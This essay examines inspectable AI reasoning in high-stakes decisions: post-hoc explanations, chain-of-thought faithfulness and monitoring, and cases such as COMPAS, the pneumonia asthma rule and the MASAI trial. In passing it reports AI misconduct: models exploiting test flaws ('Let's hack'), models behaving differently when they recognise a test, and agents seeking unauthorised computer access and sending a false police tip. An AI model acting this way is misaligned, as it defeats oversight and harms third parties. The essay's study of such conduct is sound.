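# Inspectable model reasoning and the decision to deploy AI in high-stakes uses

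## What it means to inspect a model's reasoning

Inspecting an AI model's reasoning means examining how the model reached an output, as well as whether the output was right. This matters to organisations that use AI models in decisions about people's health, money or liberty, because the model with the best test results may be one whose workings nobody can follow.

A hospital might be choosing between two programs for triage, which means sorting emergency patients by urgency. One puts slightly more patients in the right category but gives only the category. The other is a little less accurate but shows its steps, for example that a patient's breathing is fast and their oxygen is low for their age, so a doctor should come within ten minutes. A nurse can object to one of those steps, but a nurse who sees only "category 3" has to redo the assessment to check it.

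The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts a model to use and is responsible for the results. The *developer* is the company that built the model, and it can usually see much more of the model than the hospital can. Triage is a *high-stakes use*, meaning that an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or safety, or is hard to reverse. Deciding a benefits claim is also a high-stakes use, but drafting the hospital newsletter is not.

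The hospital has three main options. It could require reasoning that its staff can review, rely on tested performance alone, or require more as the stakes rise. The choice depends largely on how useful the visible steps are. *Inspectable reasoning* is any account of how a model reached an output, provided a reviewer can read and check the account. The term covers at least four quite different kinds of account, any of which can be readable but wrong.

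### Four kinds of inspection

The simplest kind of inspection needs no special tools, because it applies to a *transparent model*, one whose whole calculation a person can follow. Doctors assessing pneumonia use a scoring table called CURB-65, which gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A higher total means a higher risk of death. A reviewer who doubts a score of 3 can recount it, see which three items applied and work out what would have made it a 2. But the reviewer cannot tell from the table whether these are the right five items, or whether the patients in the original research resemble the hospital's own. To check that, the hospital needs data on outcomes, as it would with any other model.

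An *opaque model*, often called a black box, is one whose calculation no person can follow in full. After such a model produces an output, a separate method can generate a *post-hoc explanation*, an approximate account of that output. Two common methods are LIME and SHAP.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) starts from one patient's record and makes many slightly altered copies. It runs the opaque model on all of them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the real patient. The weights in this sum are the explanation. For example, they may show that for patients like this one, low oxygen raises the predicted urgency a lot and age raises it a little.

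SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the model gives the average patient a 10% risk and this patient 40%. Knowing only the oxygen level would raise the prediction to 30%, and knowing only the age would raise it to 14%. If oxygen comes first, it adds 20 points and age then adds 10. If age comes first, it adds 4 and oxygen then adds 26. SHAP averages over the two orders, giving oxygen 23 points and age 7, which add up to the 30-point gap. With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software usually estimates the average.

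Both methods indicate which inputs affected the output, but not how the model calculated the output from them. Both also depend on settings that readers of the finished chart seldom see, such as how much LIME's altered copies differ from the real patient, or which values SHAP substitutes for an input it treats as unknown. Different settings can produce different explanations of the same output.

A reviewer with access to the inside of the model can look at its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes between taking in words and producing words (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). One way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise some property from the numbers. The hospital's engineers might train one to detect whether the activations carry the patient's insurance status while the model is setting the urgency category.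 A positive result would show that the information is present, but not that it affected the category. To test that, the engineers would have to alter the activations and see whether the category changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such alterations can also shift other things and that the finer-grained methods often scale poorly.

In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor (2026) says simple probes are beginning to be used in production but judges more advanced methods not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical work. Anthropic's method turns activations into ordinary sentences, which developers judge by whether the original activations can be reconstructed from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a text can read like an explanation and serve the purpose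 of one without being one.

The last kind, *stated reasoning* or chain of thought, is the one most buyers of language models have in mind. It is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, a model might write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that the perimeter is therefore 30 cm. A reader can check every line and would spot a wrong formula. Customers often get a *reasoning summary* instead, which is a shortened or rewritten version of this text. A reader can't tell from either version alone whether the written steps produced the answer.

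### How a language model produces stated reasoning

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In each pass, the model takes in all the text so far and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, which then goes through the model again. This loop produces both the reasoning and the answer, and no separate part of the model tracks the calculation and produces a description of it.

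In the triangle example, once "13" is in the text, every later pass has it as an input, so the model doesn't have to work out the third side again. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to a scratchpad for intermediate results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the scratchpad matters. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, in which information moves up through a stack of layers during each pass. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token, so a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, has to go through the text at some point. In this sense, the stated reasoning is part of the computation and serves as its working memory.

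Training strengthens the effect because developers reward reasoning models mainly for correct final answers and let the intermediate text take whatever form helps reach them. Korbak and colleagues think the text mostly stays readable because the models first learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

Still, a model can do a lot of computation between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of simple operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, that a model can carry out without passing through anything a person could read. They count every written token as readable. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the chain is at most 11,662 operations long. The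 unwritten part of the model's work therefore has a limit, though the figure is not a count of reasoning steps, because each operation is very small.

The limit on unwritten calculation depends on the model's design. In a Transformer with *L* layers, activations of width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, the depth of that calculation grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*), so doubling the length of the text adds very little. In a recurrent network, which carries activations directly from one token to the next, the depth grows with (*L* + *T*) log *D*, so a long text allows a long unwritten calculation. Some experimental models go further and feed their activations straight back in without writing tokens. DiffusionGemma also departs from the standard design, producing its text through repeated passes of revision, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that it keeps most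 of the transparency of token-by-token reasoning.

In September 2026, as Hashim recounts, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more calculation before writing anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputes the report but says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was unintended. A deployer that judged one version of a model by its stated reasoning would have to reassess the next version.

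A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its computation. Barez and colleagues argue that this is because a Transformer works along many routes in parallel, while a text is a single line of steps that can follow at most one of them. They cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced the model's activations and found features that behave like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") working alongside features for addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. However, it gave that description after answering, whereas text written before an answer may influence it.

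Even then the influence may be small. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut a small model's reasoning short at successive points and found that the answer changed along the way in only 32% of queries. Meaningless filler such as rows of dots can also improve performance on some tasks, which suggests that part of the benefit of written reasoning comes from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words.

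These findings are consistent with the working-memory argument once we account for task difficulty. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model *needs* to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely *tends* to. The case for treating the text as part of the computation is strong for a long proof or a plan with many stages. It is weaker for judgements the model can make in one pass, which may well include assigning a triage category that an experienced nurse would assign at a glance.

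### Faithful, plausible and monitorable

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly states which factors caused the output and how. Barez and colleagues split this into four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would make a difference. The answer must depend on the steps. The explanation must be complete, meaning that it omits no critical cause, though it need not list every internal operation. And the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its field. Soundness doesn't quite fit this definition, because an explanation can correctly record a bad argument. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but still list soundness as a necessary condition.

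They use the triangle example again to show how an explanation can fail. If the prompt contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may write out its usual steps and copy 32 as the total without mentioning the hint. Most of that explanation is correct geometry, but it leaves out the reason the answer changed.

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds convincing to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Fluent text tends to be plausible, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that it is tempting to treat a readable trace as the model's actual reasoning.

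*Monitorability* is how accurately a reviewer, human or machine, can determine a given property of a model's behaviour from the available material. It varies by property, because the same text can be good evidence on one question and useless on another.

Barez and colleagues discuss a medical case that shows the differences. A model reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. Suppose the hospital's triage model works partly like that. Its output for a patient with chest pain depends mostly on the patient's resemblance to past patients, and otherwise on a missing blood test that the model treats as normal. Its stated reasoning cites textbook signs and mentions the missing test, but not the resemblance.

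This explanation is plausible because it reads like a competent doctor's note, but it is not faithful because it omits the main cause. Whether it is monitorable depends on what the hospital wants to know. Reviewers can use the text to catch the model filling in missing tests, provided the model regularly writes this down when it does so. They can't use it to tell whether the model will fail on patients unlike any in its training data.

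Much of the interest in stated reasoning comes from the fact that it can be monitorable without being faithful. Korbak and colleagues point out that models exploiting a flaw in a test have often written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A reviewer who finds that has learned something important, even if the rest of the text is incomplete. But harmless-looking text is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, at least on tasks where the model did not need to write its reasoning out. Monitorability also may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their stated reasoning as developers scale them up.

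### Before deployment, at each decision and after a failure

Reviewers can look at a model's reasoning at three different moments, and each calls for different access.

Before deployment, the hospital has weeks to decide whether to use the model at all. Its reviewers can run the model on the records of thousands of past patients whose outcomes they know, change one detail of a record at a time and read the stated reasoning for a sample of cases. For this they need the exact version that the hospital will use and permission to run it freely. They may also want the activations because, as Apollo Research (2026) explains, a model that can both deceive and recognise a test may appear harmless during the test and behave differently in use. Taylor reports that such behaviour is already threatening the validity of some audits. Where a model might behave this way, good test results are weaker evidence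 of safety, so evidence from inside the model matters more. A hospital that rents a model over the internet will generally have to rely on the developer or an outside auditor for that evidence.

At each decision, the reviewer is a nurse with perhaps a minute. Before acting, the nurse needs an account of this particular patient that can be checked against the patient's chart, which activations don't provide. Korbak and colleagues describe automated monitors that can do part of the review by reading a model's stated reasoning and flagging suspicious cases for blocking or closer review. The familiar danger at this stage is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A well-written explanation might reduce this bias by giving the nurse something to check, or increase it by sounding right.

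After a failure, an investigator needs the exact input, the model version and its settings, the full stated reasoning and what the nurse saw on the screen, so someone must have decided beforehand to keep these records. Running the model again is a poor substitute. Software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a second run can produce different reasoning and even a different category, and the developer may have withdrawn that version. Asking the model to explain its earlier decision produces new text, with the same weakness as the account of 36 + 59. If the hospital stored only a reasoning summary, the investigator has a paraphrase of an already incomplete record. With a scoring table like CURB-65, the investigator could reproduce the score from the table and the patient's five values.

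## The case for requiring reviewable reasoning

The strictest answer to the hospital's question is not to use a triage model unless staff can review how it assigns each category. People who hold this view think tests on past patients are useful but miss some dangerous faults. They also think someone harmed by a decision is owed more than an assurance that the model is usually right.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

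The best-known version of the argument is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to a common compromise in which an organisation keeps its opaque model and adds a post-hoc explanation.

Rudin treats such an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the second model gave the same output as the first for every possible patient, the hospital could replace the first with the second, which people can follow. So if the hospital still needs the opaque model, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a nurse looking at one patient's explanation can't tell whether it is wrong.

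Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it. The conclusion about the model is too strong, because good test results might justify relying on a model no matter how poor its explanations are. But it does hold for a nurse who has only the explanation to judge the model by.

Matching a model's outputs isn't enough to explain it, since two models can reach the same outputs through different calculations. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts and parole boards use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS scores partly from race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can use race to approximate the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin thinks this may well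 be what happened, and would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The first step of this argument applies only partly to LIME and SHAP, because neither tries to imitate the model everywhere. Rudin's complaint about missing detail fits them better, though it concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that an image classifier relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A viewer could see which parts of the picture the classifier used, but not how it used them.

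Reviewers also need to combine a model's output with information the model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects many don't know it is missing. A scoring table shows every factor it counts, so a nurse who knows that a patient has just run in from the car park can see the point for fast breathing and discount it.

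Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand from the start. What makes a model understandable varies by field, and Rudin declines to give a single definition. *Stop Explaining* suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a transparent one performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task.

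Neither rule forbids an opaque model that is better. Rudin accepts that such cases could exist but reports never having encountered one, and argues that a transparent model need not be less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly says that black boxes should not be used for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and questions whether they ever are. A hospital that does have to choose between transparency and accuracy needs some further reason to choose the less accurate model.

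### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

Researchers faced that trade-off in the mid-1990s, when they compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The predictions were meant to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients.

Neural networks predicted patient deaths most accurately. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the patient's details into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5. Despite the networks' wide lead, the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

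A rule in another model, a less accurate one made of readable if-then statements, put them off. According to the rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that sent them home because of the rule would have withheld the care that was lowering their risk.

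The flaw did not show up in tests of accuracy on past data because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data. Asthma patients in the test set also died less often, so a model scored better by rating them low-risk. The records showed who had died *given the treatment they received*, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it. The records contained little evidence on that for asthma patients, because doctors usually sent them to intensive care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the same kind of model can be suitable for a health insurer and still need repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

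The researchers knew ways to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They were more worried about similar faults they hadn't found. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

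Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a more flexible kind of readable model. It has roughly this form:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, breathing rate) + …

Each *f* is a graph showing how one feature raises or lowers the score, and each *g* is a coloured grid for a pair of features. A fixed formula turns the total into a probability. The asthma effect appeared again, and doctors could remove it or redraw the graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The model also rated patients with no recorded blood urea test as lower-risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well.

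The pneumonia case is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal a fault that accuracy scores miss, but weaker evidence that the model must be transparent for anyone to find the fault. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule because the simpler model had. A tester could have checked by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. With 46 features, the tester could even try each one. Testing gets much harder with combinations of features, or with a model that takes free text as input, because the tester has to guess what to change. Someone reading the rules would come across asthma without having suspected it, though they would still need enough medical knowledge to see the problem.

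### Reasons that a person can contest

A typing error can also lead to a wrong decision about one person. According to Rudin's lecture slides, a parole board turned down Glenn Rodriguez because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If 1% of them are entered wrongly and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. *Stop Explaining* contrasts COMPAS with a model that predicts arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. A prisoner could check that prediction in a minute using only their age, sex and number of prior offences.

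Teachers in Houston went to court over a score they couldn't check. From 2011 their school district rated them partly with EVAAS, SAS software that compares the progress of a teacher's students with the state average. The program divides the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and a score below −2 puts the teacher in the lowest of five bands. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

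SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and wouldn't disclose them even to the district, which didn't audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. A correction would have required it to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

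In May 2017 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go ahead (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director, but they couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had found that unfair, and the Houston judge thought the teachers were in the same position.

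The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including that EVAAS was too poor a measure for any rational employer to use, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So a score could be good enough for the district to adopt and still be an unfair basis for dismissal if the teacher had no way to check it. This distinction is central to the argument from accountability, because better average accuracy would not have resolved the teachers' complaint that they could not check their scores.

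The case settled that October without a final judgment on that claim. According to a union statement that Ravitch (2017) reposted, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

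Some of the teachers already had letters giving a reason, insufficient student growth as shown by their scores, but they had no way to find out whether it was true. The case therefore supports a right to check a result more directly than it supports a right to readable reasoning. A claimant's expert who could rerun an opaque model on the correct data might catch a wrong input without understanding the model.

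However, rerunning a model won't tell people which factors to object to. For much of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to screen childcare benefit claims for fraud. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality, according to the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone. A family can hardly complain of discrimination if it doesn't know that its dual nationality raised its score. Cofone argues that public bodies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, even where AI makes this harder.

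The chance to object also has to come early enough to be useful. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025, after AI had linked her to a fraud case. She stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December.

Similar problems arise when AI systems act on their own. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". It begins with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's internal agents spent several days working to get unauthorised access to computers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

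When a person does something like this, courts often have to decide what that person knew and intended. For some offences, Just Security explains, prosecutors must prove through direct or circumstantial evidence that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful and meant to break the law. An agent's readable reasoning might help show whether a false police tip was a confused attempt to help or a deliberate deception. It might also show what the company running the agent could have known beforehand. Without that text, investigators have to infer the agent's purpose from its actions, as they often do with people. Unreadable reasoning therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to hold someone responsible.

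### What the position means for language models

A large language model is not transparent in Rudin's sense. *Stop Explaining* counts deep learning models among those too complicated for anyone to understand, and stated reasoning doesn't change this, because much of the calculation happens between the written tokens. Rudin's position, strictly applied, rules out using a language model to assign triage categories wherever a scoring table would perform as well.

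It still allows language models a supporting role. Rudin accepts opaque models as aids for exploring data and setting a baseline. Similarly, a hospital could have a language model find the breathing rate and blood pressure in a patient's notes, ask a nurse to check them against the chart, and then use a table to work out the score.

Rudin's argument about post-hoc explanations doesn't apply directly to stated reasoning, because a model that writes its steps before the answer takes them in as input, so the text isn't a second model imitating the first. But stated reasoning has a similar problem. Any text short enough for a nurse to read leaves out some of what affected the output, because a complete record would be far too long and detailed.

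Others who want reviewable reasoning accept an incomplete record. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees stated reasoning as a partial answer to the black-box problem. It acknowledges that the text may not perfectly reflect the model's computation but says the two often correspond at a high level. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, expect monitoring of this text to become more important as developers deploy AI in higher-stakes settings, because a monitor can step in when the text reveals a worrying intention. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, call this kind of monitoring a "fragile opportunity". All three are mainly concerned with catching misbehaviour, so someone could agree with them and still think stated reasoning is a poor basis for refusing a benefits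 claim.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes instead that research on models' inner workings will succeed before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. That research may one day satisfy an auditor, but it does not yet give the nurse any reasoning to read.

Some of this disagreement arises because people want reasons for different purposes. Anyone looking for another rule like the asthma one needs to know what influenced the output, and an unfaithful account could mislead them. Someone appealing a benefits refusal may need only a justification that the agency will defend. If the letter gives a monthly income of £2,400 and the payslip shows £1,400, the claimant can win on that point even if the figure didn't affect the model's output. But a letter can also discuss income in detail and omit that nationality affected the decision.

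*What Counsel Cannot Verify* (2026), from the barristers' chambers No5, takes the stricter view even for legal research. It argues that checking a finished answer can't establish whether the system was justified in taking each step, and that an answer citing only real cases may still misread them. The second point is right, but a lawyer can catch a misreading by opening the cases. Knowing how the model arrived at the misreading is more useful for judging whether its next answer will have the same fault.

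### The objection that people are opaque too

Nobody can inspect a doctor's brain either. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* makes this comparison, noting that we have no direct insight into the roughly 100 billion neurons in each of our heads. A nurse who picks a category at a glance may later give reasons that had little to do with the choice. If hospitals can trust nurses because of their training and experience, it seems inconsistent to demand a full account from a model.

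Defenders of the requirement can reply that institutions have ways of testing what people say, so they have never depended on inspecting brains. A Texas teacher facing dismissal has the right to hear the evidence, cross-examine each adverse witness and present evidence in response. If a principal calls the teacher's lessons disorganised, the teacher can ask which lessons and what went wrong in them, but nobody could question an EVAAS score in this way. In the air traffic controllers' case, even questioning the laboratory's director wasn't enough, because the decisive evidence was a technical result that the controllers couldn't test again.

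Responsibility is another difference. Rudin points out that a prisoner can spend extra years in prison because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the score is unaffected. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that AI tools in national security shift power from agency lawyers to engineers, which makes it harder to ensure that agencies comply with the law. A fault in a widely sold model can also affect more people than one nurse's blind spot, because it recurs wherever the model runs.

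Human reasons may not be faithful either, but they have the advantage of coming with a person who can be questioned and held responsible. A hospital could provide some of that accountability for a model by naming a staff member who must defend each decision. In one respect, a model is easier to test than a witness, because a tester can give it the same case a hundred times with a single fact changed. But the person who wants to challenge a decision usually can't run those tests, and in Houston even the school district couldn't.

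## The case for relying on tested performance

Others would let the hospital use the more accurate triage program even if nobody can follow how it works, provided the hospital tests it thoroughly first. They value reasons too, but they think evidence that something works is usually more dependable than an explanation of why it works, especially in medicine. They also point out that choosing a less accurate program harms the extra patients it puts in the wrong category.

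### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on many treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible theories have a much worse record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people developed lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win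 approval, although their developers usually had some theory of why they should work.

London thinks the demand for explanations makes more sense in structural engineering than in medicine. Engineers can explain why an arch will hold because they know most of the causes that matter. Medical knowledge has far more gaps, and a doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient with several illnesses is often relying on associations that colleagues can't inspect either. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because it is easier to follow, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of a benefit that makes up for these harms.

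London also has an answer to the asthma rule in the pneumonia models. The rule correctly predicted who would die under standard care, but using it to decide who could go without that care would have been a mistake. London therefore wants developers to validate a model for one stated task, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and to discourage other uses. London is right about the error, but someone still has to notice that the two tasks differ, and the pneumonia researchers noticed because they could read the rule.

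The comparison with drugs is weaker in two other respects. A developer can replace a model overnight, whereas aspirin's chemistry stays the same. The argument also depends on people knowing little about the causes at work. Benefits claims are closer to engineering, because legislators wrote the rules that determine a correct decision, so an agency can't say that nobody knows why a claimant qualifies.

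### Trusting a process for its record

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* gives the example of a doctor who believes that a model for predicting sepsis is trustworthy, and discusses what would justify that belief. One answer is reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people who read the time from a good watch are justified in believing it, even if they know nothing about how watches work.

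In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this theory to medical AI and call the result computational reliabilism. The evidence for a model's reliability includes tests against known answers, checks that small changes don't disrupt its results, its past successes and failures, and expert judgement. With enough such evidence, a nurse could be justified in believing that a patient belongs in category 2 without being able to reconstruct how the model reached that answer.

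Durán and Jongsma accept that this isn't enough to justify *acting* on the output. A reliable prediction that a patient will die within a month doesn't settle whether to continue treatment, which depends partly on what the patient wants. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that the gap between knowing something and being justified in acting on it is general, so it isn't a special problem for opaque models. But the gap still limits what a good record can do for someone like the Houston teachers, who needed a way to challenge their own scores.

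### False comfort from explanations

A hospital uneasy about relying on test results might add post-hoc explanations as a safeguard. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) call this a "false hope" in the title of their article. As Mayo (2022) reports in *The AI/ML Wars*, they object that such explanations "have no performance guarantees" and that researchers rarely test how well they perform. The hospital would be using untested explanations to reassure itself about a model it could have tested directly.

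The saliency maps that Rudin criticised could mislead a doctor in this way. If a map highlights part of the left lung in a chest X-ray, a doctor who sees a shadow there will probably assume that the model responded to the shadow, when it might have responded to the edge of the heart or to a texture that the X-ray machine left in the image. The doctor may then trust a wrong diagnosis more than they would have without the map, though experiments with clinicians would need to test whether this happens in practice.

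Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers validate each system on as many different populations as possible. They compare AI to paracetamol, which doctors consider safe and effective because of randomised trials, despite competing theories of how it works. Mayo also quotes Babic and colleagues (2021), who call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" and want regulators to look at how a system performs "in the hands of its intended users". Testing with those users matters because a model that does well alone may do badly with staff who ignore it or trust it too much.

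*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends these explanations against their critics. It accepts that they are only approximate but argues that they can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Someone who relies on tested performance can accept the claim about accuracy if the evidence supports it. A hospital could run a trial in which half the staff see the explanations and half don't, and keep the explanations if they improve accuracy. Help with justifying decisions is harder to measure, because a persuasive justification may be wrong.

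### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described on Twitter a cancer patient choosing between two surgeons. One is an AI that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works, and the other is a human who cures 80%. Hinton asked whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Most patients would presumably say no, since the AI fails half as often. But the two percentages don't show who the patients were, among other things. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that the AI might have learned mostly from white men's data and might do consistently worse for women and Black people.

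A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of patients have typical tumours and the AI cures 95% of them, but it cures only 70% of patients with unusual tumours. Its overall cure rate is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, patients with unusual tumours should choose the human. A hospital that sent the typical tumours to the AI and the unusual ones to the human would cure 92% of patients, more than either surgeon alone.

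*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* argues that everyone should choose the AI if both surgeons fail on the same very severe cases and the AI fails on fewer of them. If their failures have different causes, the best choice depends on the patient. The paper also points out that the human cure rate is an average over many surgical teams, some of which may cure more than 90%.

Mayo notes that the human surgeon may have been given the hardest cases, in which case some of the gap in cure rates comes from differences between the patients. "Cured" could also mean free of cancer after one year or after ten. And the question leaves out a third option, a transparent system that does as well as the opaque one, which Rudin thinks is usually available.

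Filling hardly any of these gaps would require the AI to explain itself. The hospital could fill most of them by assigning patients at random, following them for long enough and reporting the results separately for different tumours and groups of patients. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* concludes that a patient who knows only the two overall rates should choose the AI. So Hinton's question is still an argument against a ban, but a hospital choosing a surgeon would need to know much more than those rates.

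### A trial with 106,000 women

Researchers in Sweden ran a trial of this kind on an opaque model that helps radiologists read mammograms, the X-rays used in breast cancer screening. The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists could not see why it had picked them.

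The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the detection rates an expert panel gave in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

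| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, meaning the researchers set out to show that the AI method was not much worse than the usual one. They decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher, a ratio of 1.20. The rate was 12% lower with AI, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just below the limit, so the AI method passed. But the range also includes 1, so the apparent fall in interval cancers could be due to chance.

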